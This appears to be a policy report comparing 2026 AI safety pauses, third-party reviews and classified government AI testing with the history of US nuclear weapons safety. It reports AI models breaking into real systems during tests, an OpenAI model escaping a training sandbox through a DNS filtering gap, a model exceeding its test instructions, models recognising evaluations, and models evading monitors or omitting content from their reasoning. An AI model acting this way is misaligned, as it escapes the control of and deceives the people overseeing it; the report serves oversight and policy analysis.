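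A few weeks later, Anthropic gave METR far more access, sharing extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Sending a model test questions for ten days would have been a poor way to find that out, because the evidence was inside the company.

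Sharing records with an outsider can also expose gaps in a company's own checks. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed in August, while collecting material for METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

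### The two-week halt announced in August

OpenAI's pauses mostly came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July, staff with limited access to a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to write new tests.

The larger halts that summer came after OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could restart. It also halted reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system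 rewards the attempts that succeed, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold when it published this account on August 18.

A second trigger came on August 7, when OpenAI decided that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

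During the pause, engineers put stronger barriers between the models and the internet and removed shared services that an attacker could exploit. They also extended monitoring, which had covered only the work OpenAI considered riskiest, to every RL run and evaluation in which a sufficiently capable model used tools. Under the new procedure:

1. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators.
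2. If those investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes.
3. If the teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

A model could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Even so, the rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep the job running, as in submarine certification but not in the shuttle launch decisions. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent as much as the activity being monitored.

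The extra time also produced better evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1, less than four weeks after the company first suspected that Astra was at the Critical level, further evaluations had confirmed it. Under OpenAI's own rules, that finding required stronger safeguards. This fits the first section's best argument for delay, that stronger evidence is harder to ignore. However, OpenAI had already restricted Astra when it only suspected the model was at that level, so the safeguards were not all due to the finding.

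Outsiders can check only part of this account. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its methods and findings. But OpenAI did not give the start and end dates of the two-week halt or say how much training it had planned for those weeks, so outsiders can't tell how much the pause slowed the company down. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this is a general problem, because companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra worked on METR's investigation and has a professional interest in more such work, but the missing dates support the complaint.

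### The escape in September

On September 20, about a month after OpenAI described its new barriers, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and that the kill switch failed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the model had reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1.

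The August work had evidently not closed every route to the internet. However, OpenAI had said it was only starting to introduce some of the new controls, and it stopped again when they failed.

In October, OpenAI described the repairs in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It moved frontier training and evaluation offline and had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between supposedly isolated tasks. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), monitors now automatically stop a job if they detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

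OpenAI's engineers, like those who redesigned the shuttle's booster joint, had a known fault and could test the replacement. But the new joint had to hold back the same hot gas on every flight, while OpenAI's barriers have to contain successive models, each of which may be better than the last at finding gaps. The repairs may therefore need regular retesting. OpenAI seems to accept this, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to "hit pause" again.

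Condon's article also suggests what outsiders could see. Condon dated the decision to Friday, September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI has since dated the pause from September 20, so the public apparently did not know about it for several days. Outsiders had more evidence where the agents had interacted with other people's systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education could examine their own websites and report whether they had found harm. The evaluator Transluce reported an attempted break-in at the Education Department that OpenAI had not confirmed. But none of them could inspect the training environment that OpenAI was repairing.

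OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was more specific about when it would end a pause of its own. In its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests and named three conditions for restarting them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of the test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on each condition when most of the work resumed around October 1. AISI was still assessing its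 own changes, but readers could compare what it had promised with what it said it had done.

It is also unclear whether anyone at OpenAI could have forced a pause against the wishes of the company's leaders. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is rewriting, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders are also responsible for keeping up with competitors. To their credit, they did stop work in August and September, at what OpenAI called "great cost", but both times they were responding to a serious incident. A pause over an ambiguous warning, when a rival was about to release a better model, would be stronger evidence that OpenAI has an effective way to stop work.

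Anthropic at first told Axios that it did not need a similar halt because its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By late September, both companies had reported slowing their RL training to improve safety, according to Cotra.

### Safety cases for training

While its strongest models were paused, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each increase in capability can bring new and complicated behaviour, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation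 of incidents.

On November 18, OpenAI set out a wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model passes through three stages, with a review before it moves from one to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers who train and test it | Isolated environments |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI's staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
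| External deployment | Customers | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

The review before internal deployment is probably the most useful addition. Outsiders may not know that a model exists until the company releases it, yet hundreds of employees may already be giving it access to code and internal systems. If a review at that point finds a problem, the company can also retrain the model without having to withdraw a product.

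Whether a safety case helps will depend on the people who write and read it. The Nimrod aircraft had a finished safety case, but the independent adviser had not read the reports behind it. An AI company also has to update its safety case much more often than an aircraft manufacturer does, because another month of reinforcement learning may change the model's behaviour and make the earlier argument wrong.

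### METR's review of the Anthropic risk report

Anthropic has published something close to a safety case, and METR's reviews of it show how little can follow from a finished document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models the company had by July 15. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes a list of limitations and an assessment of the report by Claude.

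On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

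For its review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and it described its effort as relatively lightweight. It could evaluate the argument but could not have held back a model. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's criticism, though it redacted nothing, and METR said that it had not changed any conclusion.

METR's doubt about the methods matters more than its agreement with the conclusion. If a company would probably write "the risk is low" whether or not that was true, the sentence is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model would get a reassuring report 95 percent of the time. If a dangerous model would also get one 70 percent of the time, the chance of danger after a reassuring report is

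(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.076

The report has lowered the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10 percent to 7.6 percent. If better methods meant that only 10 percent of dangerous models got a reassuring report, the chance would fall to 1.2 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show how a reader can learn very little from a long report, even when its conclusion is correct.

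METR's reason for agreeing, that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, is also temporary. It may be true in July and false by the next spring, whereas an argument based on good safeguards or good alignment might still hold as capability increases.

METR had raised a similar objection earlier, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Outside reviewers can also improve a safety document even when they have no power over the product. That spring, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then received a revised version on March 3 and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. This review may have done more immediate good than the one of the February report.

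### Models that recognise tests

Longer testing may also reveal less than people hope, because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026), and Anthropic warns in its risk report that the problem may be more common than the company believes. In this respect, a model is more like Boeing's inspectors, who knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, than like a new medicine, which does not work better because it is in a clinical trial.

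After the AISI incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the two organisations disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. How the models would act elsewhere depends greatly on which explanation is right. Running the same test for another month would not settle the matter, since a model that recognised the test at the start could keep recognising it. More realistic tests or observation of the model in ordinary work might settle it. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with automated auditors that search for misbehaviour.

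Many evaluators also read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers or acts. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this text does not always accurately reflect a model's aims, and said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in it.

In December 2026 AISI reported that this and other ways of watching models were getting weaker, in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying paper, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the properties that make a model easy to oversee were declining faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results:

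- Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.
- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.
- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45 percent of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15 percent.

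The last result is less alarming than it sounds, because AISI told the models to escape, used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and left out the runs in which the model refused, 64 percent of the total. If the refusal rate was the same in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there. The monitor also caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But the direction of change is bad for anyone who relies on a long test period, because the chance of finding a hazard in time, *d* in the first section's formula, could fall from one model to the next even if evaluators had the same number of days.

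### What 30 or 90 days amount to

Capabilities also change while the evaluators work. METR measures them partly by time horizon, the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR reported on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the growth over *t* months is

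growth = 2^(*t* / 3.6)

| Period | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI's September pause) | 1.07 times |
| 14 days (OpenAI's RL halt, announced in August) | 1.09 times |
| 30 days (the federal testing window) | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times |
| 6 months (the GPT-4 tester's period) | 3.2 times |

If the best models can do ten-hour tasks when a 90-day review begins, the best models when it ends might manage 18-hour tasks. Anthropic's risk report covered models up to July 15, and METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days later. By then, the trend would have multiplied the length of tasks the best models could do by about 1.8. METR's judgement that the July models were too weak to cause a catastrophe could still be right, but readers in late October needed to know about newer models.

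At the current growth rate, the field's best models would advance modestly during a month of testing, but the length of tasks they can handle would more than triple during a six-month review like GPT-4's. That rate may not continue. Time horizon also doesn't measure danger, since a model that handles longer tasks may be no more likely to misbehave and may even be better aligned.

The table also distinguishes stopping training from postponing a release, though people often call both delay. OpenAI stopped RL on its latest models, whereas a company that only postpones a release can keep training its next model, and its staff can use the finished one, perhaps to speed up that training. In mid-July 2026 Anthropic already had an internal-only model, "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown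 calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

Several 2026 incidents happened before a model's release or in tests separate from the release. OpenAI's model escaped during training. Claude broke into real systems during evaluations, and Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in a government test. Withholding those models from customers for another 90 days would not have prevented any of these incidents, and more tests in badly isolated environments could have caused others.

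AI companies still mostly set their own rules for the period before release. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Another is that it wrote a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. A developer needs some flexibility when the science changes every few months, but it can also use that flexibility to keep training after an ambiguous result.

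## Nuclear weapons safety under classification

A company can redact the evidence behind a safety review, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment, but a government can withhold far more by classifying it. The United States has built nuclear weapons under classification since the 1940s, the longest record of a dangerous technology whose safety only people with clearances could check. Many of the documents are now public, though some took more than 50 years to be released.

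### How a weapon could go off by accident

In most modern nuclear weapons, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium called the pit. To start a nuclear explosion, the weapon's electrical system sets off the shell at several points at almost the same time, and the blast compresses the pit. A stray current during an accident could do the same. A crash or fire could also set off the explosive at a single point. That should not cause a nuclear explosion, but it would scatter the plutonium as a fine dust that people can inhale. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the dust could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one square kilometre if the plutonium burned without an explosion.

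Early bombs had their nuclear material in a separate capsule, which the crew inserted on the way to the target. In the late 1950s the military began to receive "sealed-pit" weapons, which were always fully assembled. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave assurances in 1958 that the risk of an accidental detonation was a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). (The archive is a research group in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified documents.)

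Bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. In March 1968 the Pentagon set numerical limits on the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation: one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, then devised a new electrical safety system. Barriers isolate the firing circuit, and two switches called strong links control the only ways in. One switch closes only when it receives a coded signal from the operator, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. If each has less than a one in 1,000 chance of closing wrongly, the chance that both do is less than

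1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The multiplication is valid only if the two strong links fail independently, and a hot enough fire could destroy both. The engineers therefore added a weak link, which the weapon needs in order to detonate and which should fail before the strong links do.

| Feature | What it does | Main limit | US weapons with it in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak links | Keep stray current from firing the weapon | Do not stop a crash from setting off the explosive | 52 percent |
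| Insensitive high explosive | Detonates only in impacts above about 1,200 miles per hour, against 100 for the older kind | Has about two-thirds of the energy per pound | 25 percent |
| Fire-resistant pit | Contains molten plutonium for hours in a fuel fire | Fails if the explosive detonates | Some of the newest |

### Two bombs over North Carolina

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each had an explosive yield of four megatons, roughly 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Sandia's engineers reported on the accident the following month. The National Security Archive (2022) published fuller versions of their reports, which describe what happened to the first bomb:

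1. The aircraft pulls the safety pins out of the bomb as it tears apart, much as if the crew had released the bomb deliberately.
2. The parachute opens, and a battery inside the bomb activates.
3. The bomb continues through its normal arming sequence.
4. The arm/safe switch is still set to "safe", so the bomb does not detonate.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, and its arming sequence stopped earlier than the first bomb's. But the impact turned its arm/safe switch to "armed" and broke the switch's contacts. A crash could therefore move the type of switch that had kept the first bomb from detonating.

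After the 1961 accident over North Carolina, the Air Force told the public that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said privately a few years later that the country had escaped one "by the slightest margin of chance". In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in a secret memo that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Jones also thought this type of bomb was not safe enough for the airborne B-52 patrols that carried it, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

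The memo became public in September 2013, as Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) reported. The journalist Eric Schlosser had obtained it while researching *Command and Control*, a history of nuclear weapons accidents, and gave it to the *Guardian*. The Energy Department released a much fuller copy of the 1961 analysis in 2021.

In the Air Force's defence, the switch on the first bomb worked as designed. But the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents, so the public statement was far more confident than the evidence justified. Bombers kept flying armed patrols until 1968, and people living under their routes had no way to know what Sandia's engineers had found.

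### Why older bombs stayed in service

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's head of weapon development in 1973. According to Schlosser, Peurifoy said that nobody could still presume the older bombs were safe, though he did not claim they were unsafe. He wanted to retrofit every nuclear weapon carried by aircraft. Sandia had started its review with these weapons because of past crashes and frequent incidents with arming switches, according to a copy of the findings in its *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*.

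Some managers at Sandia were the first to resist, because they feared a retrofit would suggest the laboratory had been wrong for years. But Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, was persuaded, and in November 1974 he wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw the laboratory, that seven kinds of air-delivered weapon needed to be retrofitted or retired.

Sandia's engineers also showed officials a board of weapon parts that they had burned and crushed. Fire can char a circuit board so that it conducts electricity where it should insulate. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, estimated that some 5,000 people had seen the briefing by 1990. (William Stevens managed nuclear safety at Sandia, and "S2C" stands for safety, security and use control.)

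The military had practical reasons to resist. Commanders needed weapons that would work at short notice, and retrofits to old weapons competed for money with their replacements. Pride also mattered. Sandia's staff had once called a safety device a "goofproofer", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. Some defense officials reacted angrily to the burned parts because they took the briefing as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

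The main response to Fowler's letter was a joint study by the Pentagon and the energy agency in 1975 and 1976. The study could not establish, for any weapon, how severe a fire or crash would have to be to cause a nuclear detonation. Senior officials reasoned that since no weapon had detonated by accident, they could "do more studies" and wait for better weapons. NASA's managers drew a similar conclusion from the shuttle's safe flights. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's later recommendations in principle in 1979, but nobody began modifying the weapons until 1984, eleven years after engineers had identified how to do it.

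All of these officials were cleared to see the evidence, but classification kept it from most of the people who could have put pressure on them. Agencies also kept information from each other. A Sandia physicist who surveyed weapon safety in 1959 had trouble getting accident data from the armed services. In the 1970s the Joint Chiefs ran their own study of the stockpile and did not give Sandia the results, even though a Sandia employee had worked on it full-time.

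### The missile on the alert bombers

Sandia's engineers were especially worried about the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile carried by bombers kept ready for take-off. A fire during an engine-start drill might detonate the missile's explosive and scatter plutonium, or even cause a nuclear explosion. In September 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them.

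In 1988 an Energy Department review chaired by Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, warned that "attention to safety has waned". The next year Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn. Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary, James Watkins, and the dispute then moved quickly.

| 1990 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Officials brief President George H. W. Bush on the missile's safety problems |
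| February 27 | The directors of the weapons laboratories raise warhead safety at a House hearing |
| May 3 | Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee ask Watkins to open the department to three physicists |
| May 23 | The *Washington Post* begins a series on the problems, and the directors urge senators to have the missile taken off alert |
| June 8 | Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announces its removal from alert bombers |
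| December | The physicists publish their report |

The Air Force was still calling the SRAM-A "a safe weapon system" on the day the directors testified (Roanoke Times, 1990). Cheney acted 16 days later, after more than 15 years of internal argument. By the end of the year he had permanently banned loading the missile on alert B-52s in peacetime. The National Security Archive credits Congress and leaks to the press with forcing the agencies to confront the problem.

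Outside attention probably hastened the decision, but it may not have been the only cause. An energy official told senators on May 23 that the government was already moving toward it and was waiting for a study due in June. The Cold War was also ending, so the Air Force had less need for bombers on alert. Glenn and the *Post* also depended on insiders, because they could not have tested a warhead in a fire themselves.

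Internal review sometimes worked well without publicity. In 1988 engineers found that a nuclear artillery shell, the W79, might go off if struck hard on a sensitive spot. The shells were in West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Past Daily recounts that officials ordered troops not to move the shells and secretly sent repair teams. In an earlier case, a safety review found that a crew member could tamper with the circuits of the Navy's Polaris A-3 missile and launch it without authorization. Richard Shay, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, judged the Navy's proposed fix inadequate. The Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars, and Shay got a pay rise.

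These successes suggest that secrecy alone did not cause the delay in withdrawing the SRAM-A. The Army could keep its shells after repairing them, but withdrawing the missile meant giving up part of the force on alert. Internal review may work best when the military gives up little to fix the problem, although the Polaris changes were expensive.

### Three physicists with clearances

House Armed Services Committee chairman Les Aspin and other members set up the panel. Sidney Drell of Stanford University led it, with John Foster of the defence contractor TRW and Charles Townes of the University of California, Berkeley. The members of Congress asked Watkins to give the panel "full access" to the department, its laboratories and any studies under way. He promised full cooperation and named an official to help. The physicists were not complete outsiders, since Foster had once directed the Lawrence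 Livermore weapons laboratory.

They published most of their report but put the discussion of individual weapons in a classified section. In the public part, they expressed concern that serious problems known for at least a decade had not been addressed. New three-dimensional computer simulations had also shown that an unintended nuclear detonation was more likely for some warheads than experts had believed.

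The panel also criticised the safety process. The government had created a weapon safety committee in 1989, but its members were also responsible for developing or operating the weapons. Stevens says that officials handled the committee's first two issues, one of them the SRAM-A, on "party lines", and that the Pentagon could outvote the Energy Department five to one on its parent committee. The panel proposed "red teams" to look for flaws in each weapon, and an advisory committee that would report directly to the two secretaries. In any dispute, it wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who said a weapon was safe.

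One difficult case was the Trident II, a new submarine missile. Its eight warheads sat around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate, and they contained the older, more sensitive explosive. The Navy had chosen that explosive in 1983 to preserve the missile's range. Using the safer kind would have meant making the warheads smaller, carrying seven instead of eight, or losing about 10 percent of the range. The panel asked for an immediate policy review.

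The Navy made a cheaper change on the panel's advice. Its crews began attaching the warheads only after the missile was in its launch tube, so that an accident during loading could not set them off. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, reported this in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* in July 1991. Members of Congress had asked him to check the panel's work, and he had a clearance and the same full access to records. He objected that the panel's three eminent physicists had largely overlooked the older Trident missiles, which had the same arrangement and were far more numerous.

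The government later retired many of the least safe weapons. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the Los Alamos Study Group concluded in the 1990s that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved. The organisational reforms were less durable. Stevens found that increasingly junior officials attended the 1989 safety committee, and in 1994 the government merged it with another body.

### The case for keeping safety information secret

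Some safety information would help an attacker. If the Polaris flaw had been published before the Navy could protect the vulnerable circuits, a disloyal sailor could have learned which ones to tamper with. In 1961 Stevens worried that even the military's own manuals contained too much information about how the weapons worked, and recommended making them less detailed and giving them to fewer people.

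Defenders of classification can also point to the accident record, since no US nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. That is reassuring, but the number of accidents is too small to show that the risk was tiny. There had been about 30 serious accidents by 1968. Suppose that each had carried a 5 percent chance of a nuclear explosion. The chance of getting through all 30 without one would have been

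0.95^30 ≈ 0.21

So the country could have had a clean record by luck, even if the risk in each accident had been 50,000 times the limit set in 1968. The record is even weaker evidence of safety because some of the accidents involved bombs without their nuclear capsules.

Weaver, a systems engineer at Sandia, explains that the laboratory instead bases figures such as "one in one million" on passive safety features in the design, with only limited non-nuclear testing. Checking such a figure requires examining the design, which requires a clearance. The Drell panel and Kidder showed that such a review is possible, but Congress had to request both reviews, and did so more than 15 years after Fowler's letter.

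### The Moynihan Commission and the cost of secrecy

In 1997 a bipartisan commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan published the *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy*. It described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot see. The commission accepted that some secrets are necessary and argued that the government would protect them better if it kept fewer. It wanted officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. Under its proposal, most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency renewed them, and nearly all would expire after thirty.

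On that schedule, Jones's 1969 memo would have come out by 1999. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapon designs fall under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, which makes them secret from the moment they are created. But the government could have published the memo's main conclusion, that a single switch had prevented a disaster, without including a wiring diagram.

Moynihan also argued that secrecy can keep information from the government's own leaders, citing decoded Soviet messages that the Army withheld from President Truman. Similarly, in early 1958 President Eisenhower and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs gave Britain's prime minister an optimistic account of nuclear weapon safety, unaware that sealed-pit weapons were about to enter the arsenal.

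Officials may also want to keep an error secret for reasons other than keeping information from an enemy. Sandia warned in a 1959 survey that an accidental detonation could provoke a public reaction leading to "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". News of a near miss might have had a similar but milder effect. Kelly, in *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*, quotes the *Guardian*'s finding that the government repeatedly denied that safety flaws had put American lives at risk. Executive orders have long forbidden officials to classify information merely to hide mistakes, but people without clearances cannot check whether officials comply.

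Kidder's report suggests that overall safety results can often be published without the dangerous details. He graded every US nuclear weapon from A to D on its safety features and published the grades, while the public version left out some sensitive figures. Readers could see that a Trident warhead had received a C without learning how to build or sabotage one. This may be harder with a classified AI benchmark, because the questions themselves can be sensitive.

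Stevens had less success sharing what he knew. He meant his safety history for wide distribution among government weapons specialists, but Sandia restricted it because of its detail. He wrote a shorter version, but the Energy Department raised its classification to secret. The National Security Archive requested the history in March 2014 and published a redacted copy in November 2022.

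## Classified government testing of AI models in the United States

Government testing of AI models in the United States began at a civilian science agency that published some of its results. In June 2026 President Trump gave an intelligence agency the deciding role and ordered a classified test. This change allows a rough comparison between classified testing and an earlier, more open version, which is impossible for nuclear weapons safety reviews because the United States made the weapons secret from the beginning.

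### CAISI and its 40 evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to MeriTalk, CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

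Under these agreements, the government can test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so evaluators can measure what a model can do and not just how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not say how many it had published. A letter from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cites two, both on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though there may be others. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI's work was therefore only partly open even before June.

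### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed the order on June 2. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the text, which gave agencies 60 days to create the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities".
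2. They set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

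The NSA director makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. The term could mean setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model has reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although people often describe them as coming before public release. The public may wait longer, depending on how long the partners have exclusive access. The whole process is voluntary, and according to the order, nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

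The benchmark is also narrow. It measures whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, not whether it would do so against its developer's wishes, so a model that was concealing its aims could get the same score as one that was not. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, which includes alignment, to security. Testing for hacking ability is still useful, since several of the 2026 incidents involved models breaking into real systems. But even a careful 30-day review under this order would not establish whether a model is aligned.

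### From 90 days to 30

Gizmodo published a leaked draft from May in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which confirms reports that an earlier version gave the government up to 90 days with a model. The draft's testing section was otherwise almost identical to the final one. The benchmark was already classified, the NSA director had the same role, and the draft ruled out compulsory licensing in the same words.

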